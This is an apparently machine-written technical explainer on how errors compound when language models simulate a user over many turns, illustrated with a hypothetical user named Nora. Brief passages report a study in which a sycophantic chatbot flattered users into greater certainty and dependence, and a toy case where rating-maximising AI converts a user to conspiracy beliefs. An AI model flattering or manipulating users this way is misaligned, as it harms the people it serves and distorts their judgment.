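# Compounding error when simulating a person over many turns of interaction

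## What it means to simulate a person turn by turn

A user simulator is a model that predicts the next message, choice or belief of a person interacting with an AI system. Developers use simulators in place of people to test a chatbot before release, to generate practice conversations for training it, or to estimate how weeks of contact with a product would change someone's opinions. Each prediction covers one turn. To simulate a whole conversation, the developer feeds the simulator's output back in as though a person had written it, and asks for the next turn. A small mistake in one turn then becomes part of the input for later predictions, and the resulting growth in error is called compounding error.

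### The loop

*A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as $P(u_t \mid C_{t-1}, \Psi)$, the probability of each possible utterance $u_t$ at turn $t$, given the conversation so far, $C_{t-1}$, and a description of the person, $\Psi$. The description can range from "an average user" to one individual's full record of chats and documents.

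Suppose Nora is deciding whether to leave her job at an insurance company. She gives herself three months and talks it over with a chatbot once a day, for about 90 turns. Her leaning can range from 0 (certain to stay) to 1 (certain to leave), and it starts at 0.50.

The simulator receives the description of Nora and an empty history, and writes her first message, perhaps a complaint about a manager who passed her over for promotion. The chatbot replies with, say, a question about her savings, and both messages join the history. The simulator then receives the same description with the longer history and writes Nora's message for day two. This repeats until the conversation reaches a turn limit or the simulator outputs a signal that she has finished.

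*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes almost exactly this loop, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the user and at most six turns per conversation. Before each message, the simulator writes a short private plan, which never enters the history. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on customer-service chats. At every turn it produces a reason, a score for how committed the customer is, and the reply. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated choices instead of words. They predicted a user's preferences, drew a simulated choice from a list of recommended items, added the list and choice to the history as if they had observed them, and repeated the step. When contact lasts months, the history also needs managing, so *DIAL* (2025), which simulates the users of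 a mental-health support chatbot, supplies a profile and summaries of earlier sessions along with the current conversation.

### From flight bookings to role-play

Turn-by-turn simulation of people is older than language models. Engineers of telephone booking systems wanted software that could learn by trial and error when to ask, confirm or apologise, but they had far too few recorded calls. *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) puts the typical collection at about a thousand dialogues, while one group was working with some $10^{87}$ possible dialogue states. So the engineers built artificial callers, some of which followed hand-written rules and always gave the same answer in the same situation. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a statistical caller that chose its next action from the system's last action alone. Each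 reply suited the question, but the dialogue as a whole could make no sense. The caller might give New York as the departure city and, one question later, as the destination. Scheffler and Young fixed this by adding an explicit goal, a table of what the caller wants, and Pietquin added a crude memory of what the caller had already said. These goals stayed fixed for the whole call, though a real caller may give up a window seat on hearing that an aisle seat is much cheaper. The agenda-based simulator of 2007, which *MUSE* (2026) calls the most prominent rule-based framework, managed the caller's goal with a stack and hand-written rules.

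Language models removed most of the manual work of simulating users, since a developer can simply instruct one to play a user. In *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommender chatbots, the prompt contains a task description, an optional persona, what the user is looking for and the conversation so far. The toolkit can use a second prompt to determine whether the user continues. But companies train chat models to be helpful and consistent, and people are often neither. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared matched models before and after that training on five collections of conversations, and found that the untuned versions wrote more like people. The models were small (7 to 24 billion parameters), and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that untuned models may lose some of a person's inner state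 over long contexts. Instruction-tuned simulators also have a long-run problem called persona drift, in which they gradually depart from the person they were told to play. Other groups now fine-tune models on real users' messages.

### Passing one test and failing the other

One-step error is the error in predicting the next turn when the simulator has the true history. In a rollout, the simulator's own predictions become input for its later ones. The horizon is the number of turns in the rollout, about 90 for Nora's three months. A teacher-forced test measures one-step error by giving the simulator the real history before every prediction. A free-running test evaluates a rollout by letting the simulator continue from its own output and comparing the whole run with reality.

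Three days of Nora, with invented numbers, are enough to distinguish the two. Her real leaning stays at 0.50 throughout. The simulator has two faults. It puts her 0.04 too high each day, and it exaggerates momentum, multiplying any gap between the leaning in its history and 0.50 by 1.5 the next day. (A slightly eager message draws a slightly eager reply from the chatbot, and the simulated Nora overreacts to it.) From a leaning $x$, the simulator therefore predicts $0.54 + 1.5\,(x - 0.50)$.

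| Day | Real leaning | Teacher-forced prediction | Error | Free-running prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the simulator passes the teacher-forced test every day. The test doesn't reveal the exaggerated momentum because each prediction starts from the real history, in which Nora is still at 0.50. In the free run, the first day's gap of 0.04 grows to 0.06 on day two, and a new error of 0.04 brings the total to 0.10. By day three the error is almost five times the one-step error, and the simulated Nora is asking how to word a resignation letter while the real Nora is still at 0.50. The multiplier on old gaps determines whether errors grow, level off or die away, so a simulator that shrank old gaps would have ended much closer to the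 real Nora.

*Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) used 697 recorded travel dialogues to test three simulators of callers, both on predicting a real caller's actions and on holding whole conversations. Given the real history of unseen dialogues, 40% of the actions predicted by Pietquin's goal-driven model matched the real caller's, compared with 38% for a simpler model by Levin and colleagues and 18% for the 1997 design. Each model then held 150 conversations of its own with a booking system. Pietquin's model came closest to the real calls in length, but it did worse than Levin's on how often and how quickly callers completed a flight booking. Schatzmann and his colleagues suspected that the model's fixed goal was the cause. They also noticed that the simulated calls were fairly realistic at the start but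 less so later, when callers revise their bookings. Some of the mismatch may come from the booking system, which they had to write themselves because the original systems were unavailable.

Current work still uses teacher-forced tests, and these can look like free-running tests. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) scores simulators at several checkpoints in the same dialogue, but every model gets the true dialogue up to each checkpoint, so no generated turn feeds into the next. Even with that help, UserLM, a model trained to write as users do, realised the requested intent at every checkpoint in only 2% of dialogues. In a free-running test, its later turns would also have been conditioned on its earlier errors.

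In a free-running test, once the simulated Nora writes something that the real Nora did not, the chatbot replies differently, and no record exists of how the real Nora would have answered. Researchers therefore compare groups. Chen and colleagues sorted 3,866 real customer-service sessions into 762 groups, each with the same merchant and with customers of similar personality and initial needs, and tested whether simulated sessions resembled the real ones in their group. A good score means that the simulator gets people like Nora roughly right, though it could still be wrong about Nora herself.

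### Her words, her leaning, her decision

How much error is tolerable depends on what the developer wants to know. Matching the exact words is the hardest target and usually the least useful. Nora would not phrase the same complaint identically twice, and a short description of her fits many people. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same few traits may well invent conflicting further traits. They do not count this as a model error, because the description never picked out one person. It is normally enough for the wording to be something such a person might write. But errors in wording can still matter, because the chatbot receives only Nora's words. A message with the wrong tone can draw a different reply, and that reply can shift her leaning.

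Nora's changing state is a different target for the simulator. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "cognitive state" for anything that affects how a person evaluates what an AI does, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. In Nora's case, her leaning stands in for all of these. The simulator should get the direction and rough size of each change right, though perhaps not the exact day. Chen and colleagues allow for differences in timing by matching the real and simulated commitment scores in order while letting one sequence run faster than the other. Claude 4.5 Sonnet inferred those scores from the transcripts and people checked a sample, but nobody measured the customers' commitment directly.

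A simulation can also be judged on its conclusion, which here is whether Nora leaves or stays. This is easier to predict when she leans strongly one way, since many different paths end in the same answer and a leaning of 0.80 gives the same result as one of 0.95. Near the middle of the scale, a small error is enough to flip the result. In the customer-service data, the outcome was whether the customer left contact details, and 51.24% of real customers did. When general-purpose language models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the customers, the rate ranged from 5.8% to 79.7% depending on the model. They matched the outcome of the individual session 50 to 59% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. These models had not been trained on such customers, which put them at a disadvantage, but the same is true of a chat model that a developer simply prompts to play a user.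 The sessions were also short, at 3 to 15 turns.

### Why anyone wants to run it for months

A chatbot may have changed Nora's standards along with her plans, so it is hard to find out whether the chatbot is good for her just by asking her.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They were randomly assigned to a chatbot that readily endorsed their actions or to one that did not. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot ended up more certain that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. User ratings alone would therefore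 have favored the flattering chatbot, and the harm was visible only by comparison with the people assigned to the other one. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that people's approval of an assistant may not track how helpful or reliable it is.

It matters which Nora does the judging, as Carroll and colleagues show with a toy case. An AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but once he has become a believer he rates each further one at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, then over any horizon longer than two steps its best policy is to convert him. Letting the original Bob judge everything avoids that, but it ignores any later change of mind. A therapy chatbot built on that rule could go on encouraging a client's unhealthy habits of thought because the client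 approved of them at the start, even if he would later have come to question them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules and found that every one either rewards unwanted influence or is so cautious that following it often means doing nothing.

Another candidate for the judge is a counterfactual evaluator, a real or modelled person whom the AI being judged never influenced. For Nora, this is the version of her who spent the same three months thinking about her job with friends and a spreadsheet but no chatbot. She is free to change her mind, so the rule does not hold her to her original views, and the chatbot cannot win her approval by influencing her. But she may still be worse informed, if the chatbot would have told her something true about her pension.

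An experiment like Cheng and colleagues' can supply such a comparison for the average participant over a short chat. Nothing similar is available for one person over three months, because Nora lives through that period only once, either with the chatbot or without it. A model has to simulate at least one version of her. Before release, it has to simulate both, using a rollout with the chatbot to forecast where she will end up and one without it to provide the judge. Carroll and colleagues proposed a similar approach for recommender systems in 2022. They estimated where a new recommender would push users' preferences and compared that with where the preferences would go under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender. Their learned model tracked the shifts well, though the users were hand-built simulations and each training record was ten steps long.

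Estimating the chatbot's influence on Nora means comparing two 90-step rollouts, one with the chatbot and one without it. If the first ends at 0.70 and the second at 0.55, the chatbot's apparent influence is 0.15, which is less than the error that the simulator in the table had built up by day three.

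## How error per turn adds up or dies away

Most of the theory of long rollouts uses some variation on the arithmetic of Nora's invented simulator, where each day multiplies the old gap by 1.5 and adds 0.04.

### The recursion

Let $x_t$ be Nora's real leaning after $t$ turns and $\hat{x}_t$ the simulated one, so that the error is $e(t) = \hat{x}_t - x_t$. The real Nora moves from one day to the next by some rule $f$, and the simulator applies its own rule $g$. Adding and subtracting $g(x_t)$, the prediction that the simulator would have made from her real leaning, gives

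$$e(t+1) = g(\hat{x}_t) - f(x_t) = \big[g(\hat{x}_t) - g(x_t)\big] + \big[g(x_t) - f(x_t)\big].$$

The right-hand bracket is the one-step error, which a teacher-forced test measures. Call it $b$. The left-hand bracket compares two predictions by the same simulator from starting points that lie $e(t)$ apart. If the simulator multiplies every such gap by the growth factor $L$, this bracket equals $L\,e(t)$, and so

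$$e(t+1) = L\,e(t) + b.$$

Setting $L = 1.5$ and $b = 0.04$ reproduces the errors of Nora's first three days. By day five, the simulated Nora has reached the top of the scale and is certain to resign.

Applying the rule $T$ times gives

$$e(T) = L^T e(0) + b\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{T-1}) = L^T e(0) + b\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1} \quad (L \neq 1),$$

and $e(T) = e(0) + bT$ when $L = 1$. The sum has one term per day because the simulator makes a new error every day and then multiplies it by $L$ on each day that follows. The term $L^T e(0)$ is what remains of a wrong starting point.

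Suppose the simulator starts in the right place and errs by only 0.01 a day, always in the same direction.

| $L$ | Error after 10 turns | After 30 turns | After 90 turns | Turns until the error spans the whole scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 | never |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.35 | off the scale | about 70 |
| 1.5 | off the scale | off the scale | off the scale | about 10 |

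All four simulators would score 0.01 on a teacher-forced test. With $L = 0.9$, a tenth of the existing error disappears each turn and 0.01 is added, so the error levels off at $b/(1-L) = 0.1$. But an $L$ below 1 does not by itself keep the error small. At $L = 0.99$ the limit is 1, the entire scale, and the error is already 0.60 after 90 turns.

The growth factor $L$ also determines how much a more accurate simulator helps. Halving $b$ to 0.005 halves the final error when $L = 0.9$. When $L = 1$, it doubles the usable run from 100 turns to 200. When $L = 1.01$, the run increases from about 70 turns to 110, and when $L = 1.5$, it increases by fewer than two turns.

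An error in the starting point follows the same pattern. If the description of Nora puts her at 0.60 when she is really at 0.50, the effect of that error falls below 0.01 after 22 days with $L = 0.9$. With $L = 1$ it stays at 0.10, and with $L = 1.01$ it doubles in about 70 days.

In practice, the growth factor $L$ probably varies from turn to turn. Nora may shrug off a stray remark about her commute but dwell for days on one about her manager. The factors multiply, so a day at 1.5 followed by a day at 0.6 leaves an old error at 0.9 of its original size. An error can therefore grow on some days and still shrink overall, as long as the product of the factors is below 1. The ends of the scale also limit how large an error can get, but by the time it reaches that limit, the simulation is no longer useful.

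### Bias and noise

Random noise adds up more slowly than a constant bias because errors that are too high cancel much of the effect of errors that are too low. With $L = 1$ and independent errors of standard deviation 0.01, the variances add, so the standard deviation of the total error after $T$ turns is $0.01\sqrt{T}$. This is about 0.09 after 90 turns and 0.32 after 1,000. A simulator with a bias of 0.01 every turn is off by 0.90 after 90 turns and by the full width of the scale after 100.

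Noise is also milder than bias at other growth factors. With $L = 0.9$, the standard deviation from noise levels off at 0.023, while the error from bias levels off at 0.10. But noise still compounds when $L$ is above 1, because the simulator amplifies each random slip before later slips can cancel it. At $L = 1.01$, the standard deviation is as large as the whole scale after about 270 turns.

A developer can reduce noise further by averaging a hundred runs of the simulation, which divides the noise by ten. Averaging doesn't reduce bias, because every run has the same bias. A teacher-forced score should therefore keep the sign of each error. An average error size of 0.01 could come from either a biased simulator or a noisy one, and their forecast errors after 90 turns differ by a factor of nearly ten.

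When the developer compares a rollout with the chatbot to one without it, a bias that makes Nora too eager by the same amount in both cancels out of the difference. Noise doesn't cancel. Two independent errors, each with a standard deviation of 0.095, give a difference with a standard deviation of 0.13, nearly as large as the apparent influence of 0.15 in Nora's example. Bias also remains if it differs between the two runs. For example, a simulator that overreacts to encouragement from a chatbot makes that error only in the run with the chatbot.

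### When the simulator gives probabilities

A language model assigns probabilities to many possible messages, and the real Nora is not fully predictable either, so comparing them requires a distance between two probability distributions. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) uses the Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a heap of sand spread along the scale, the Wasserstein distance is the average distance the sand has to travel to turn one heap into the other, using the plan that makes that average smallest.

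If the real Nora moves up or down by 0.02 with equal chance and the simulated Nora does the same by 0.03, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01. Total variation, another common measure, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 1, its maximum, because the two Noras never land on the same number. Asadi and colleagues used a more general version of this example to argue that the Wasserstein distance better matches the intuitive idea of a close prediction.

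The growth factor now becomes a Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest factor by which a rule can stretch the distance between two starting points. Asadi and colleagues proved that if the one-step error is at most $\Delta$ from every possible state, then the error after $n$ steps is at most

$$\Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

This is the solution to the recursion when the simulation starts out correct. The proof uses the same split as before, with an inequality in place of the equals sign.

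In this theorem $K$ can be the simulator's constant or the real system's, whichever is smaller. A steady person's smaller constant still gives little protection against a simulator that amplifies gaps, because $\Delta$ must then cover the one-step error in states the real person never reached. Suppose the real Nora closes a tenth of any gap between her leaning and 0.50 each day, so that her factor is 0.9. On day three the simulator puts her at 0.69 and predicts 0.825 for day four. From 0.69, the real Nora would move to 0.671. The one-step error is therefore 0.154, almost four times the 0.04 that the teacher-forced test found on her real history. To use her factor of 0.9, the developer needs a $\Delta$ large enough to cover this error too.

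The theorem also requires the sequence of actions to be fixed in advance, but a chatbot's replies depend on what Nora says. To apply it, a developer has to treat Nora and the chatbot as one system. A chatbot that mirrors its user's enthusiasm then raises $K$ even if Nora herself is level-headed.

Asadi and colleagues showed that the bound is exact for a deterministic linear system whose model makes the same error at every step. For most other systems, it overestimates the error. $K$ is a worst case, so one touchy subject can set its value for the whole conversation, and the bound doesn't account for errors that cancel. Asadi and colleagues also tried limiting $K$ by capping the weights of neural networks that predicted the motion of a cart balancing a pole and of a swinging pendulum. When they trained controllers inside these models and tested them on the actual tasks, an intermediate cap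 worked best, presumably because a network with too small a $K$ can't follow the real motion.

### The simulation lemma

An older result, the simulation lemma, uses total variation to bound how far an error in a model can distort the total reward the model forecasts. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, wanted a program that learns to act well in an unknown environment within a reasonable number of steps. They needed the bound because such a program plans with a model built from limited experience. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma's modern form and an improved version.

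Let $d$ be the largest total variation distance between the simulator's next-turn probabilities and the real person's, over all possible histories. Picture a real and a simulated Nora living side by side, with their random choices matched as closely as the probabilities allow. As long as they share a history, they make the same next move with probability at least $1-d$. The chance that they are still together after $T$ turns is at least $(1-d)^T$, so the chance that they have parted is at most

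$$1 - (1-d)^T \leq T \cdot d.$$

The probability of any event on day $T$, such as Nora having resigned, can be off by at most this much. With $d = 0.01$ and 90 turns, the simple bound $T \cdot d$ gives 0.90 and the exact expression gives 0.60.

Suppose the developer scores each day from 0 to 1, perhaps for how satisfied Nora is with the chat, and adds up the scores. The daily errors then add up to at most $d\,T(T-1)/2$, which is of order $T^2 \cdot d$. For 90 days, this bound is 40 points out of 90. After about 200 days, it exceeds the highest possible total, so it no longer rules anything out. Lobel and Parr trace the excess to the step that adds a fresh $d$ every day, as though the two Noras could part again after they had already parted. Their version, which uses $(1-d)^T$ throughout, gives a bound of 30 points for 90 days and never exceeds the maximum.

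Some papers describe this growth as quadratic in the horizon and others as linear, but the two descriptions are compatible because they measure error on different scales. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats "horizon-squared" compounding error as a major problem for learned models. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, describes linear growth as the best one can hope for in general, but measures error relative to the largest possible total, which itself grows with the horizon. Even without this rescaling, the growth is at most linear when only the end of the run counts. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that for a single reward between 0 and 1 on the final state, the simulation contributes an error of at most $T \cdot d$. This bound applies when a developer asks only whether Nora ends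 up leaving.

Lobel and Parr's bound is tight, meaning that some pair of systems reaches it exactly. In their example, the real system stays in a good state forever, while the model has a small probability of leaving that state at each step and never returns. For Nora, this would mean that the real Nora never resigns, while the simulated Nora has a 1% chance of resigning each day and can't return to her job. After 90 days, about 60% of the simulated Noras have left their jobs. If they could return, the error might be far smaller, but $d$ alone does not show whether they can.

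Jiang's form of the lemma requires only a small average error over the situations that arise in reality, not a small error everywhere. A teacher-forced test draws its histories from those same situations, so in principle a good teacher-forced score guarantees that error grows no faster than linearly. But the score has to be in total variation, which is a strict measure. Nora's simulator predicts exactly 0.54 when the truth is exactly 0.50, so its total variation error is 1 on the first day and the lemma gives no useful bound. The same problem arises with messages. If a reader can nearly always tell a simulated message from a real one, $d$ is close to 1, however well the simulator tracks her leaning.

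Measuring $d$ is hard. Kearns and Singh assumed that the learner can observe the full state of its environment, but a user simulator receives only Nora's messages, not her state of mind. The developer can treat the whole conversation so far as the state, but then states rarely repeat, so there is usually only one real reply from which to estimate a whole distribution.

Jiang suspects that a mismatch of this kind explains why learned models have a bad reputation for compounding error. Developers often train these models to make one definite prediction with a small squared distance from the truth, but a small squared distance does not imply a small total variation. Smoothness can justify such training, because if nearby states lead to similar totals, a small error in the predicted state does little damage. This is again a condition on how much the system stretches small gaps.

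### Errors in learned models of machines

Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, examined how these errors behave in practice. They built linear systems with three state variables and set the poles, the numbers that determine whether a disturbance shrinks or grows. A pole corresponds to $L$, and the system is stable if every pole is below 1 in size and unstable if any pole is above 1. They trained neural networks on 100 recorded runs of each system, then had them predict 100 new runs from their own output.

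In the stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady value. Differences in stability mattered little among systems with poles below 0.25. As the poles approached 1, the predictions deteriorated quickly, and above 1 they diverged so fast that Lambert and colleagues could not practically compute or plot the errors.

Lambert and colleagues then varied almost everything else. More random noise in the system raised the error but did not make the predictions diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to 81 made the error compound rapidly, but only because the larger systems were less stable. When the researchers held stability constant, the faster compounding disappeared. Deeper networks, larger layers and different amounts of training data had little effect in the linear systems.

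Lambert and colleagues also simulated three robots: a cart that balances a pole (cartpole), an arm that moves its tip to a target (reacher) and a four-rotor drone that holds itself level (quadrotor). The type of model sometimes mattered a good deal, but no type was best for all three. The error curves were similar for cartpole and quadrotor, which both have to balance around an unstable point, but different for reacher. They concluded that the dynamics of the system often matter much more than the design or training of the model.

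A better language model may therefore not be enough to simulate a person accurately if the person, or the person together with the chatbot, amplifies small differences. Experiments on robots can't show whether people do this, so it has to be tested with people. Predicting the robots was also easier than predicting a conversation in one respect, because the models received the true sequence of actions. When a model mispredicted the cart's position, the recorded pushes on the cart stayed the same, whereas a chatbot would have replied differently to a mispredicted message.

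An error that levels off can still be large. Lambert and colleagues found that in most cases the error levelled off only after the predictions had become useless for controlling the robot. On the linear systems, a model that predicted zero at every step did about as well over long horizons as the neural networks. The equivalent for Nora is a simulator that always answers 0.50. It doesn't use its earlier output, so its $L$ is 0 and nothing compounds, but its error is the distance between 0.50 and the real Nora's position. A flat error curve is a good result only if it stays below the curve for a constant guess like this one.

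On recorded flights of a 27-gram drone, models trained on less frequent measurements predicted more accurately, even though the same number of steps covered a longer stretch of time. A simulator that moved Nora forward a week at a time would need 13 steps to cover three months instead of 90 daily ones. This would help only if the error per week stayed well below seven times the error per day, which isn't guaranteed.

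### Must long outputs fail?

According to a popular argument, any system that builds on its own output will fail if it runs long enough. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied it to language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $p$ of leaving the set of correct answers, then an answer of $T$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-p)^T$. At $p = 0.01$, that is 37% for 100 tokens. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated the conclusion in September 2025. By the same argument, any 90-turn simulation with a 1% error rate per turn would have a 60% chance of failure.

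The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun acknowledged in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025) in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

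Independence matters because the chance that all $T$ steps are correct is the product of each step's chance of being correct given that all the earlier ones were. If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, each of those chances is $1-p$. Suppose instead that a simulator gets 1% of turns wrong, and that all the wrong turns fall in the same 1% of conversations, perhaps those with users who write in dialect. Then the other 99% of conversations contain no errors, however long they run.

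Errors may also cluster within a single output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk of error comes from a few key tokens, so the exponent should reflect the number of those tokens rather than the total length. If only five of Nora's 90 conversations could change her mind, a 1% error rate on each of those gives a 95% chance of getting all five right. The paper's evidence is a synthesis of other groups' findings about tokens in text only, and nobody can say in advance which five conversations will matter to Nora.

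Dependence between errors can also make things worse. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a case where earlier errors stay in the text that the model reads and raise the chance of later ones. If the starting rate is $q$ and $c$ measures the influence of each earlier error, the error rate at step $t$ is roughly $q(1+c)^{t-1}$. This is the recursion again, with $L = 1 + c$. With $q = 0.01$ and $c = 0.05$, the rate passes 10% at step 49. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. This dependence doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, since an error has to occur before it can affect later steps, but it makes flawed runs much worse.

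The assumption about repair matters even more for simulated people. $(1-p)^T$ is the chance of a flawless run, and few uses of a simulator need one. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) counts an output as a success if it comes within a set tolerance of the correct one, so a single wrong step need not be fatal. Miranda proposes a different comparison, with a model in which a run can leave the right track and come back. Let $u(t)$ be the share of runs that are off track at turn $t$, and $r$ the chance that such a run recovers on the next turn. Then

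$$u(t+1) = (1 - r - p)\,u(t) + p,$$

which has the same form as the recursion for Nora's leaning, with $L = 1 - r - p$ and $b = p$. Without recovery, 60% of runs are off track after 90 turns at $p = 0.01$, exactly as in the simulation lemma. If a run has a 10% chance of recovering on each turn, the share levels off at 9%, even though only 40% of the runs have never made a mistake.

Miranda has described how to test which of the two models fits real systems better but has not reported results. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) takes the other side, arguing that a language model cannot itself roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. The model can't change words it has already written, but the damage need not be permanent, because a later sentence can correct an earlier one. For example, the simulated Nora can write on Tuesday that she was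 only angry on Monday.

Miranda's main example of recovery is a system with a verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, rejects bad steps and lets the model try again. A simulation of Nora has no such checker. Unless someone checks with the real Nora, a run that has drifted from how she would behave can recover only through the simulated Nora's own steadiness or the chatbot's replies.

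## What happens when the simulator reads its own earlier output

The recursion for Nora's error adds the same one-step error $b$ every day, but in a rollout $b$ can grow. Developers fit a simulator to real conversations, and on the first day of a run its input looks much like them. By day three, the history describes Nora as undecided but also shows her drafting a resignation letter. Few real conversations have that combination, so the simulator's next prediction is likely to be worse than its predictions in a teacher-forced test.

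*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) calls an input that could not occur in reality "fake". It points out that two errors combine from the second step onwards, because the model is imperfect and its input is also wrong. *Learning Powerful Policies by Using Consistent Dynamics Model* (Sodhani, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) adds that a model trained on recorded transitions has no control over what the recordings contain. Recordings of real people don't contain the simulator's mistakes, so a simulator trained on them gets no practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

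A different split of Nora's error separates the two effects. As before, $f$ is the rule by which the real Nora moves and $g$ is the simulator's rule. Adding and subtracting $f(\hat{x}_t)$, the place where the real Nora would go next from the simulated leaning, gives

$$e(t+1) = \big[f(\hat{x}_t) - f(x_t)\big] + \big[g(\hat{x}_t) - f(\hat{x}_t)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is how Nora's own temperament changes an existing gap. The right-hand bracket is the one-step error at the simulated leaning, which no teacher-forced test measures.

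In the earlier example of a steady Nora who closes a tenth of any gap each day, the simulator's one-step error is 0.04 on her real history and rises by 0.6 for each unit of distance from it. So $e(t+1) = 0.9\,e(t) + 0.04 + 0.6\,e(t)$, which is the original recursion with its growth factor of 1.5. The error keeps growing only because the simulator becomes less accurate as the simulated history moves away from the real one.

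In general, if the person's factor is $\lambda$ and the one-step error is $b_0 + c\,e$, the growth factor is $\lambda + c$. Take $\lambda = 0.9$ and $b_0 = 0.01$. With $c = 0$ the error levels off at 0.10, and with $c = 0.05$ it levels off at 0.20. With $c = 0.15$ the error grows to span the whole scale after about 37 days.

### The cost of a slip

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying recordings of an expert, such as a human driver. A user simulator fits this description, with Nora as the expert and her messages as the actions. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how much small copying errors can hurt performance over a long run. Foster, Block and Misra restate this result and try to improve on it in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024).

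Let $p$ be the chance per turn that the program acts differently from the expert, given one of the expert's own histories. Each turn on which the program is wrong costs one point. In the worst case, the first mistake leads somewhere so unfamiliar that the program gets every remaining turn wrong too. A first mistake on turn $t$ then costs $T - t + 1$ points, and its probability is at most $p$. Summing over all turns gives an expected cost of at most

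$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p\,(T - t + 1) = p\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2},$$

which is of order $T^2 \cdot p$. With $p = 0.01$ and 90 turns, a teacher-forced test would find 0.9 wrong turns on average, while the bound for the free run is 41. (The exact figure in this worst case is 31, since a run can have only one first mistake.) Doubling the length of the run quadruples the bound. The simulation lemma led to nearly the same sum, and here too the square is more than an artefact of the proof. Ross and Bagnell found a decision problem with only three states in which the cost really does grow this way.

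The cost is much lower when mistakes are recoverable. Let $\mu$ be the most that a single wrong message can cost if the real Nora takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of mixed conversations in which the simulator writes the first $k$ messages and Nora writes the rest. At $k = 0$ she writes everything, and at $k = 90$ the simulator does. Raising $k$ by one changes only who writes a single message. If the simulator writes what Nora would have written, nothing is lost, and otherwise the loss is at most $\mu$. Each of the 90 changes therefore costs at most $\mu p$ on average, for a total of at most

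$$\mu \cdot T \cdot p.$$

If no slip accounts for more than three points, the bound is 2.7 points over 90 turns. If one slip can ruin the rest of the run, as when the simulated Nora resigns and can't return, then $\mu$ is close to $T$ and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

In the derivation, $p$ must be the error rate on histories the simulator wrote itself, because message $k$ follows $k - 1$ simulated messages. A situation where mistakes are easy to recover from doesn't help a simulator that keeps making them after the first one. DAgger, an algorithm Ross and colleagues published in 2011, lets the learner act and asks the expert what she would have done in each situation the learner reaches. Using it here would mean asking Nora what she would have written in conversations she never had.

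### When the horizon penalty disappears

The $T^2$ bound is derived from the average error per turn, so it has to allow for mistakes spread thinly over many runs, even though they may cluster in a few.

Foster and colleagues instead measure the share of whole runs that contain any mistake. The program and the expert have identical histories until they first disagree. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the chance of a disagreement during a run is therefore the same in real histories, where the expert is in control, as in simulated ones, where the program is. If the total score for a run lies between 0 and $R$, the expected loss is at most $R$ times the share of runs with a disagreement.

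What keeps that share small is training with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the program according to how little probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. This is also how language models learn to predict text. With $n$ recorded runs and a set $\Pi$ of candidate models, the loss is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and $T$ doesn't appear anywhere in it.

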